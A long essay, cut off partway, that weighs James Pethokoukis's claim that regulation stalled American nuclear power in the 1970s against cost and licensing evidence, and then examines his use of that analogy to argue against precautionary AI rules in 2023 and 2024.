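# James Pethokoukis on Nuclear Power Regulation as a Warning for AI Policy

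## Pethokoukis and the rise and stall of American nuclear power, 1954 to 1979

James Pethokoukis argues that in the 1970s Americans let fear and regulation stall nuclear power, which could have transformed their economy, and that precautionary rules could stall artificial intelligence in the same way. Because this is an argument by analogy, it depends heavily on what happened to nuclear power between 1954, when Congress opened the industry to private companies, and 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

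Pethokoukis is a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, and writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*. His 2023 book, *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised*, is about the gap between the future that mid-century Americans expected, with a fusion-powered economy and flying taxis, and the one they got. According to The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?*, a largely sceptical review of the book, he thinks the split between left and right matters less for the country than the one between "Up Wing" and "Down Wing".

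Pethokoukis borrowed the terms "Up Wing" and "Down Wing" from F. M. Esfandiary, a transhumanist writer who went by FM-2030 and published *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* in 1973. His newsletter essay *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* describes Up Wing thinking as an emphasis on rapid growth and technological advance to solve big problems. It describes Down Wing thinking as dwelling on the risks and limits of innovation, which he sums up as "Better safe than sorry." He counts himself an Up Winger and asks for "calculated risks."

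The Great Downshift is Pethokoukis's name for the slowdown in American productivity growth and technological progress that began in the early 1970s. He dates the first Up Wing era from the mid-1950s to 1973, when growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) fell. According to The New Atlantis, he grants that inventors had already made the easiest discoveries and that a war or an energy shock can disrupt any economy. But he thinks Americans caused part of the slowdown themselves through the precautionary principle, the view that a government may restrict a technology before there is scientific certainty that it does harm. He has in mind a general habit of letting possible harms outweigh possible benefits, and he treats the turn against nuclear power as one case of it, alongside the rules that made it hard to build high-speed rail, supersonic aircraft and city housing.

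### The reactor boom

Until 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian federal agency, held a legal monopoly on reactor technology and devoted almost all its resources to defence. On 30 August 1954 President Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened the way to a private nuclear industry (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). The act also gave the AEC the jobs of encouraging the use of nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* page. The first full-scale plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached its full power of 60 megawatts in December 1957.

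The two jobs conflicted almost at once. In 1956 a consortium around Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder near Detroit, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it burns. The AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts did not think there was enough information to be sure the design was safe. But the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, and the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, the act made the expert committee a statutory body, opened its reports on licensing cases to the public and required a hearing on every reactor application. It also added $500 million of government accident insurance to the $60 million that private insurers would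 offer, because manufacturers and utilities had said they would not go ahead without it.

Orders stayed scarce until General Electric decided to sell at a loss. In 1963 it offered to build the complete 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant for a New Jersey utility at a fixed price of $66 million. The industry called this a "turnkey" contract because the buyer had only to turn the key. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. The offers increased orders to 7 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967. By the late 1960s manufacturers were also designing much larger reactors, of 800 and 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run one larger than about 200.

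A second, larger wave brought 129 orders from 1971 to 1974. The AEC had told President Kennedy in 1962 that nuclear plants might make up as much as half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. During the boom it went further and predicted as many as one thousand plants by that year, according to *A Nuclear Renaissance?* in The New Atlantis. The country had 104 plants in 2000.

### How a reactor got its licence

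A utility needed a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and an operating licence to run it. Before the AEC granted the permit, its regulatory staff reviewed the design and the site, the expert committee gave its opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing in which opponents could take part. The operating licence first allowed tests at low power, and then operation at full power. This is a system of pre-approval, in which the regulator must approve a product before it is built and again before it is used. Beaver Valley 1, in Pennsylvania, got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence in July 1976.

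The boom overwhelmed this system. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. Sources differ on how much longer applicants had to wait. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history says the average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and over 18 months by 1970. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) gives 13 months in 1966 and 37 months in 1970. By either account, the wait grew before the environmental reviews of the 1970s began.

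Some of the delay came from a real engineering problem. Experts were confident that the containment building of a small reactor would hold even if the core melted, but they lacked that confidence for large reactors. Safety therefore came to depend on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated mock core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The mock-up differed from a power reactor in size and design, so the result proved little about real plants. But the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and lost credibility when the news came out. The hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages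 of transcript.

### Radiation limits, the linear no-threshold model and ALARA

Regulators also had to decide how much radiation a plant could release in normal operation. In the 1930s experts used a "tolerance dose", a level below which they thought exposure was generally harmless. By the early 1940s genetic experiments had led most scientists to abandon the idea of a safe threshold, at least for hereditary damage. The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer has no safe threshold either. Under the model, every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk, and doses add up over a lifetime no matter how slowly a person receives them.

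Radiation dose is measured in millisieverts (mSv). People typically receive between 1.5 and 3.5 mSv a year from natural sources, according to Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age*, a pro-nuclear essay that rejects the model. If 1,000 mSv raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer by 5 percentage points, which is close to the figure that radiation-protection bodies use, then under the model 1 mSv adds a thousandth of that, or one chance in 20,000. That effect is too small for a doctor to detect in one patient. But if a million people each received 1 mSv, the model would predict 50 extra cancers, the same number as if 10,000 people had each received 100 mSv. If there is a threshold above 1 mSv, the million people would suffer no extra cancers.

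In 1969 this kind of arithmetic became front-page news. The AEC's rules allowed an individual member of the public to receive up to 5 mSv a year from nuclear plants, and large populations an average of 1.7 mSv. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that if every American received the permitted average, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. (The rate in the example above, applied to 200 million people, also gives 17,000.) The AEC objected that they were extrapolating from high doses, and that the whole nation could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the rules allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of what they allowed in gases.

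In June 1971 the AEC still proposed design objectives that cut permissible releases by a factor of about one hundred, partly to reassure the public. The reasoning resembles the rule now known as ALARA, under which operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". An operator who gets exposure down to 4 mSv has met a fixed limit of 5 mSv, but under ALARA must keep reducing it for as long as further cuts are reasonable given their cost and difficulty. The motive comes from the linear model, which implies that every cut, however small, prevents some harm. The model does not define "reasonable", so the regulator has to judge what counts.

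### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

On 1 January 1970 President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including the licensing of reactors. The AEC, already behind on licence applications, read the law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if a party to the case raised them.

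Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the AEC to court. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency, saying that its "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the act. From then on, according to the magazine Resources, the AEC had to assess a broad range of environmental consequences, such as the warming of rivers and bays by cooling water, for each plant that sought a construction permit or an operating licence. The AEC chose not to appeal and, according to Palladium, suspended the licensing of new plants while it rewrote its procedures. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling added about two years to every decision then pending.

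By this time critics were comparing the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to a fox guarding the henhouse. People who wanted more reactors also pushed to break it up. After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It split the AEC into a research and development agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over civilian regulation in 1975 with no duty to promote the industry.

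### Orders, cancellations and Three Mile Island

The yearly figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a publication of the federal energy statistics office.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
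| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 23 | 13 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |

Permits dipped in 1971, the year of Calvert Cliffs, but reactor orders did not. Orders nearly doubled in 1972 and peaked in 1973, the year Pethokoukis says the Great Downshift began. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities put off about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974. They ordered only 13 reactors from 1975 to 1978 and none from 1979 to 2003, the last year in the agency's table.

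Of the 124 cancellations in that table, 53 (43 percent) came before 1979. An earlier count, in the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), assigns a few units to different years and places 52 of the 100 cancellations through 1982 before 1979. It counts a plant as cancelled only if the utility had ordered the reactor and its steam equipment, since an announcement alone committed nobody to anything. Even so, utilities had not yet applied for a construction permit for half of those 52 units, and had not started building any of them. The cause of the cancellations is disputed, and the dates alone cannot settle it, but they do rule out Three Mile Island as the cause of the first 50 or so.

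On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island suffered a partial meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still ranks it as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. According to The New Atlantis, it killed and injured no one on site, and several epidemiological studies found no health effects in the surrounding community. Palladium reports that no one received more than 1 mSv of radiation and that most people nearby received around 0.01 mSv, which under the linear model adds a cancer risk of one in two million. Public alarm was out of proportion to these risks. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

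The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It stationed two resident inspectors at every plant and tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. Utilities, which had already stopped ordering reactors, now began to abandon partly built ones, and had abandoned 18 by the end of 1982.

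## Did regulation stop nuclear power? His account and the evidence

In *Atomic Amazon* (2024), an essay for his newsletter, Pethokoukis notes that nuclear power's share of American energy production is about what it was 40 years ago, but he says the vision of it as the main source of energy for nearly everything ended in the 1970s. Figures from the policy scholar Roger Pielke, in a series for AEI, fit this account. American nuclear output more than doubled by 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already begun, and from 2006 to 2025 it stayed between 769 and 809 terawatt-hours a year. The question is therefore why utilities stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s and have rarely ordered any since.

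### Pethokoukis's explanation and its sources

Pethokoukis explained the Great Downshift to Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, in The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast …* (2024). As in his book, he grants that some of its causes were beyond anyone's control, but he also blames two decisions. The United States stopped spending on research as it had in the 1960s, and it began to regulate "as if regulation would have no impact on innovation."

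He attributes the research cuts mostly to the end of the space race. Total research spending is now back to its space-race level of about 3 percent of GDP, but The New Atlantis notes that the government pays for a much smaller share of it. The environmental laws of the 1970s do not surprise him, since people care more about clean air and water as they get richer, and he thinks hardly anyone who voted for NEPA expected it to make building difficult. But he is surprised that nobody made a serious effort to fix the laws once it was clear that fast growth had not come back.

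When Klein asked for evidence that the laws had done so much damage, Pethokoukis said that nobody could have built a thousand reactors under the rules then emerging. He mentioned the delays to the Alaska pipeline, a Tennessee dam held up by a small endangered fish, and studies of whether NEPA makes highways more expensive. Then he asked where the nuclear plants were. This is fairly thin evidence about reactors. The highway studies make his explanation plausible but don't measure anything about nuclear power. The absence of plants is what he is trying to explain, and it is equally consistent with weak demand or bad management.

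Pethokoukis credits a paper by Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, with prompting the book. Fair noticed that around 1970 American infrastructure spending began to fall as a share of the economy and the federal budget moved towards deficit, and he wondered whether the country had become less interested in its future. The paper supports Pethokoukis's view that the national mood changed, but it has little to do with reactor licensing.

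In AEI's *The Nuclear Race to Power the AI Economy* (2025), Pethokoukis is more specific about reactors. He lists slow regulation, high upfront costs and a shrunken workforce as obstacles (university programmes in nuclear engineering fell from nearly 100 in 1978 to barely 30), drawing on an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. He also cites the economist Eli Dourado, who thinks nuclear power is expensive mainly because the industry has had too little practice. Dourado says that with fewer regulatory barriers, companies could build many small test reactors, find out which designs work and copy the best ones.

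*Where Is My Flying Car?* by J. Storrs Hall and *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* by Jack Devanney put more of the blame on regulators. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, brought Devanney's book to a wider audience with a 2021 review. Devanney mainly criticizes the ALARA rule. He argues that because it has no fixed stopping point, any saving that makes a plant cheaper also makes further safety spending look affordable, so regulators can keep asking for more until nuclear power costs as much as its rivals. In the Klein interview and the 2025 article, Pethokoukis doesn't name any of these three men or make a claim as strong as Devanney's.

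### Reactor costs in seven countries

One way to test the regulatory explanation is to compare reactor costs across countries. If costs rose everywhere, the cause might be the technology itself, whereas a rise only in the United States would make American rules a more likely cause.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus made this comparison in 2016. They collected overnight costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, their summary for the Breakthrough Institute, calls the United States an outlier. Costs rose more gently in most of the other countries and fell continuously in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and owns the plants. They concluded that nuclear technology has no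 inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that the paper's overnight costs leave out interest and so hide much of the damage done by long construction times. They also thought the paper's own graphs weakened its case, because South Korea was the only country where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and the South Korean figures came from the utility without an independent audit. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that the paper gave the number of South Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28. In their sample of 180 reactors, more than 97 percent of projects went over budget, and the average overrun was 117 percent,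 compared with 71 percent for hydroelectric dams and 8 percent for wind farms.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that the critics had confused increases in reactor costs over time with overruns on the builders' estimates for a given reactor. They also defended leaving out interest, since interest rates and financing arrangements vary so much between countries and decades that they hide any trend in construction costs. Overnight cost is the better measure of what it takes to build a reactor, but a utility deciding whether to order one also has to account for interest.

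The result is mixed for Pethokoukis's argument. The South Korean figures, if they are right, suggest that a country can avoid the rise in costs seen in the United States, but the two countries differed in much more than safety rules. South Korea started with large imported reactor designs and had one builder, while the United States had dozens of utilities.

The timing is also a problem for his account. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus ties the surge in American costs to delays after Three Mile Island, which affected about a third of the fleet during construction. Koomey and his co-authors agree that the accident raised costs, partly through new regulation. But orders had collapsed four years before the accident, so the surge that followed it cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering.

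Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs turned upward earlier. In the seven countries he studied, they stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, early enough to explain the collapse in orders. But NEPA, which became law in 1970, cannot explain the increases that began before then, and American statutes are unlikely to explain the increases in the other six countries.

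### Rules, labour and management

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at where the money went. They first calculated the learning rate, the percentage by which a plant's cost falls each time the industry's total capacity doubles, for 107 American plants. Forecasters usually assume a rate of 1 to 10 percent for nuclear power. The actual rate was minus 115 percent, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost of a plant by 2.15.

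An average over many designs could hide progress within one of them, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. This is evidence against the idea that practice alone would have made reactors cheap. It is weaker evidence against Dourado's view, because he has small test reactors in mind and expects practice to help only once the rules allow it.

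The researchers then took one type of Westinghouse plant and divided the rise in its cost between 1976 and 1987 among 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The federal database that supplied the figures listed many reasons for the rise, including a proliferation of safety rules, work redone when designs changed to meet them, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. The accounts don't show how much of the increase came from regulation, because an extra hour of supervision is recorded in the same account whether it resulted from a new rule or a badly run site.

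They also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent, and the amount of concrete by 50 percent. Productivity across the construction industry fell by only about 14 percent. The steepest drop at nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that regulation was a cause. But interviews with workers showed that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, largely because of poor management. A survey at six plants attributed 27 percent of the lost time to missing materials and tools.

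Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the 1976–2017 rise in the containment building's cost to safety staff and quality checks interfering directly with construction. They attribute another 30 percent to research and development, mainly a new design with much thicker steel, and most of the rest to other losses of productivity on site.

The first figure covers only the direct costs of one building, so it does not measure the share of nuclear power's cost problem that regulation caused. Those costs were 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and 80 percent of the increase came after 1987. The figure also probably understates the effect of safety concerns, because the new design had safety aims too. The data start in 1976, so they cannot show why orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in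 the U.S.* gives a safer summary of the finding, that changes in safety rules were one of numerous factors.

Differences between individual plants suggest that management mattered a good deal. St. Lucie 2, in Florida, took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which the Breakthrough Institute considers fairly competitive. Beaver Valley 2, in Pennsylvania, got its construction permit in May 1974 and its operating licence in August 1987. Both plants were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and had the same federal regulator.

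Some of the new rules also followed actual accidents. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned through a room full of cables. The fire rule that followed was hardly a case of the precautionary principle, since the harm had already happened. Still, Cato notes that builders had to redo finished work when standards changed during construction, and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost.

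### Delay, interest and demand

Interest makes the blame even harder to divide. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion and the utility borrows the money in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. If construction takes five years, the first $200 million accrues interest for four years, the second for three, and so on. The table shows the total cost, including interest, when the plant is finished.

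| Interest rate | 5 years of construction | 10 years of construction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $1.11 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 12 percent | $1.27 billion | $1.75 billion |

Starting from the cheapest case, five extra years add about $150 million, and the higher interest rate adds about $165 million. Together they add $650 million, which is twice the sum of the two. If a regulator caused the delay and the Federal Reserve raised the interest rate, about half of the extra cost belongs to neither of them alone. (The example ignores inflation, which accounted for much of the high interest of the 1970s.)

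In the most expensive case, interest makes up 43 percent of the final bill. That is close to real experience. According to Gilbert and colleagues, the 2016 cost study found that interest made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an average American reactor.

Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. If demand grows by 7 percent a year, a utility needs almost twice as much capacity after ten years. If growth drops to 3 percent, it needs only about a third more, and many of the plants it has ordered are unnecessary whatever they cost. Longstreth and colleagues list slower growth in demand, more expensive labour and trouble with financing alongside the licensing delays of the 1970s. The early cancellations fit this well. Half of the units cancelled before 1979 had never reached the permit stage, so licensing had not stopped them directly, although the prospect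 of it may have deterred some utilities.

The attempted revival of nuclear power in the 2000s offers a second test. Congress provided loan guarantees and tax incentives, the NRC increased its staff by about a third to prepare for new applications, and by 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Then the recession held down electricity demand, shale gas became cheap, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan renewed public fear. Utilities started building four of the reactors and finished two. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that the revival collapsed before anyone had fully tested the regulatory system.

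### Klein's objection

Klein agrees with Pethokoukis that the United States has made it much too hard to build reactors. But he objected in the 2024 interview that other countries had their own laws and regulators, and none of them reached the future Pethokoukis describes. France gets far more of its power from nuclear plants than the United States does, but its electricity is not "too cheap to meter". If American rules had left a trillion-dollar bill on the sidewalk, Klein said, some other country should have picked it up in the next fifty years.

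Pethokoukis first replied that other countries have been less innovative than the United States, so he was not surprised that they had failed to advance nuclear technology. When Klein pressed him on why France had no very cheap nuclear power or small reactors, he said he did not know, then suggested that other countries had made different mistakes. He also said that research had become harder and more expensive everywhere, which slowed all rich countries, and that American decisions made matters worse in the United States.

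This answer is reasonable, but it is a large concession. If the general slowdown would have held back nuclear power even in a country with good rules, then better American rules might have produced more reactors but not the economy of *The Jetsons*.

Recent reactor construction abroad does not settle the argument either. China's nuclear output went from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 488 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Pielke's figures, so fast construction is possible. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that China, Japan and South Korea have all built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, but that independently verified costs from these countries are mostly missing. Recent projects in Finland and France have run far over budget and schedule under their own national regulators.

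### Radiation standards and the loosening of the rules

*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argues against dropping ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. Dropping them should be an easy way to cut costs if they add as much as Devanney thinks. Guerra and Khlaaf are responding to a May 2025 executive order that told the NRC to reconsider both, and to policy papers that blame ALARA for high costs. They do not single out Pethokoukis in this argument.

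Guerra and Khlaaf accuse the critics of citing evidence selectively. The critics stress that studies have not clearly shown harm below 100 mSv, but other research puts the cancer risk from low doses well above the international consensus estimate. International radiation bodies have reviewed the alternatives several times and kept the model because no good human data support a threshold.

Guerra and Khlaaf point out that under ALARA, operators are already supposed to weigh the cost of each further dose reduction. They concede that some regulators and operators may in practice push doses as low as they can, and would correct that case by case. This is a good reply to the claim that the rule ignores cost, but it does not answer Devanney's complaint about how cost is weighed in practice. Guerra and Khlaaf also do not estimate how much ALARA has added to the price of a plant.

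The government has begun to loosen the rules. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to change its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The 2025 executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and required the agency to overhaul its regulations. In March 2026 the NRC created a new licensing route for advanced reactors. On 1 July it proposed to keep the linear model but replace ALARA's open-ended duty with a graded approach to doses below the legal limits.

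NRC reviews have become faster. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the agency finished its technical review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 percent under budget. Early data on its new approach to licence reviews show schedules 40 percent shorter. So at least some of the old delay was avoidable, as Pethokoukis would expect. But these figures cover only the agency's reviews, and don't yet show how long a company takes to build a plant or what it costs.

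The two reactors that came out of the 2000s revival, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, are a reason for caution. They were the first to use a combined licence for construction and operation, a reform meant to spare builders late and expensive surprises. But the design was new, and construction revealed the need for 180 small changes, each of which required a formal NRC amendment. Crews at Vogtle and at a sister project in South Carolina also installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. By 2020 the estimated cost of the Vogtle expansion had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

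## Applying the nuclear lesson to AI, 2023 and 2024

Pethokoukis was arguing against new limits on AI by March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, writes in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that more than 30,000 people signed the letter.

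Pethokoukis answered within days in *No to the AI Pause* (2023). He accepted the signatories' fears as sincere, but he thought the precautionary principle lay behind the proposal and would "one day push for a permanent pause", long before anyone built a machine with general human abilities. He asked what would have happened if scientists had paused work on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s, or on atomic weapons in the 1930s. He did not mention nuclear power. The laboratories did not pause, and by September Aguirre thought a summit in Britain was the best remaining chance to slow them down, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

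Other proposals in 2023 came closer to nuclear regulation. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the country needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler 2023). This would be pre-approval, which the AEC used for reactors. Altman and the UN secretary-general also proposed an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, replied that the two fields are very different.

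President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was milder than a licensing system. It was about 20,000 words long and set out eight principles for the whole government, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its most contested part used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to give the government information about how they trained their models.

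Congress did not take up Altman's licensing idea. Adam Thierer, an R Street Institute analyst who favours light regulation, told Pethokoukis in May 2024 that a Senate working group had left general licensing out of its recommendations (*My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*). But 738 AI bills were pending nationwide, most of them in the states, and Colorado had just passed the first major one.

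### The argument in four steps

Pethokoukis made his fullest case in the spring of 2024, in a newsletter essay and two interviews. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Governments write early rules for a new technology without knowing what it will be able to do.
2. Once a bad rule is law, governments seldom repair or repeal it.
3. Few people notice the benefits that a bad rule prevents, so there is little pressure to change it.
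4. Governments should therefore rely on existing law by default and add new rules only for specific uses.

The order of the steps is a reconstruction, but Pethokoukis states the first, second and fourth himself. The third is partly reconstructed, though he comes close to it in Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), *Regulating AI*, an interview with Bronwyn Howell, an AEI colleague who studies regulation, when he remarks that people seem more worried about the bad than the good. Daniel Castro, a technology analyst he interviewed in 2023, was more explicit. He said policymakers fear headlines about driverless car accidents and will keep hesitating until they also fear headlines about the harm caused by delay.

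For the first step, Pethokoukis relies on Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* quotes Goldman's view that regulators in the mid-1990s could not have predicted what the internet would become, and that the world would be poorer if they had written their guesses into law. Howell offered the older example of early motoring laws, which required a man with a flag to walk in front of each car because people knew the danger of runaway horses. The laws dealt with a risk from the previous technology, and pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car.

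This is a good argument against detailed rules on how to build or use a model. It is a weaker argument against the Biden order's reporting requirements, since a government that lacks information can ask for it. International Policy Digest's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run* defends the order on these grounds, predicting that officials who understand AI better will end up regulating it less. (Pethokoukis later proposed a disclosure rule of his own.)

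Pethokoukis's evidence for the second step is mostly NEPA. He says its faults were obvious almost from the start, yet half a century later Congress and presidents were "only nibbling" at its edges. His main example is the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which builders started in 1967 and finished in 1979, after the discovery of the snail darter, a small fish. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because he blames NEPA for the delay in the essay but blamed the Endangered Species Act on The Ezra Klein Show.

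Nuclear power is a small part of these arguments. The essay mentions in parentheses that the United States had no reactors under construction, and quotes the futurist Herman Kahn, who complained in the 1970s that NEPA had delayed nearly every kind of energy project, including nuclear plants. Pethokoukis made the comparison more directly, though still cautiously, to Howell. He said that a reactor had just come online with no others ready to follow, "which some would blame on the regulatory climate", and that one could argue regulation "played a role". He listed nuclear power alongside European privacy law, which he thinks reduced investment in small technology firms, and housing rules in expensive cities.

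That caution is justified, given how many other things went wrong for nuclear power. NEPA is also an awkward stand-in for reactor regulation, because the AEC's licensing delays were already growing before the law existed. The licence that Altman wanted would be a closer match for the AEC's system. If GPT-4 had needed a permit in March 2023, and approval had taken 37 months, the average Longstreth and colleagues give for a reactor in 1970, OpenAI could not have released it until April 2026.

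The Biden order was short-lived. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* pointed out when the order was issued that the next president could reverse it, and President Trump did, as Solon notes in *Democrats Will Strangle AI with Woke Rules*. So the second step does not hold for every kind of rule. It applies best to statutes, which need a majority in Congress to undo, and to the agencies and court rulings that develop around them.

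Goldman argues that AI rules might grow even if nobody intends it, because expensive compliance drives small companies out of the market and leaves a few large ones. Regulators then feel they must control the large companies, which adds more rules and expense. Pethokoukis compares this to the "idea trap" he describes in his book, in which gloomy stories about the future lead to bad policy, bad policy to slow growth, and slow growth to more gloomy stories.

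### The 1990s internet as a model

Pethokoukis prefers the internet of the 1990s as a precedent for AI policy. Thierer (2024) told a House committee that Congress and the Clinton administration had made freedom to innovate the default, and Pethokoukis quotes his observation that America has no "Federal Computer Commission". Under that approach, existing laws and agencies deal with problems that arise. When Pethokoukis spoke to Howell, he listed laws that already cover AI, including those on consumer protection, product recalls, negligence and liability for defective designs.

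But the government did more for the internet than leave old law in place. Section 230, a 1996 provision, shields websites from liability for what their users post, and the Supreme Court gave online speech strong protection. Goldman stresses that generative AI has no such shield. If courts simply apply existing law, AI companies could face more liability than websites did in 1996. "Treat AI like the early internet" and "rely on existing law" are therefore different policies, and Pethokoukis recommends both without saying which he would choose.

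He is also unsure that the politics of the 1990s can return. He asked Howell whether the light regulation of the internet had been an "outlier", and she thought people may have trusted it because it came out of a military project. Pethokoukis accepts four other reasons Goldman suggests for AI's harsher reception: decades of films about evil machines, recent public anger at technology companies, partisan fights over online content, and large incumbents that may welcome rules that keep competitors out.

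The anger at technology companies is a problem for the model because it followed the light regulation he admires. AEI's *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed and Not for the Better* prefers the Clinton approach but acknowledges a widespread sense that "we didn't regulate quick enough". Even if that feeling is mistaken, the internet grew quickly under light rules and then faced demands for stricter ones.

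### Accidents, distrust and backlash

Klein put a version of this problem to Pethokoukis near the end of their May 2024 interview on The Ezra Klein Show. He began with ways the government might steer AI. It could ban AI in personalized advertising, or ban it only for people under 18. It could offer $3 billion prizes for scientific breakthroughs and put the results in the public domain. Pethokoukis replied that advertising revenue was paying for much of the research, and that policymakers should be humble about a technology that hardly anyone had heard of 18 months earlier.

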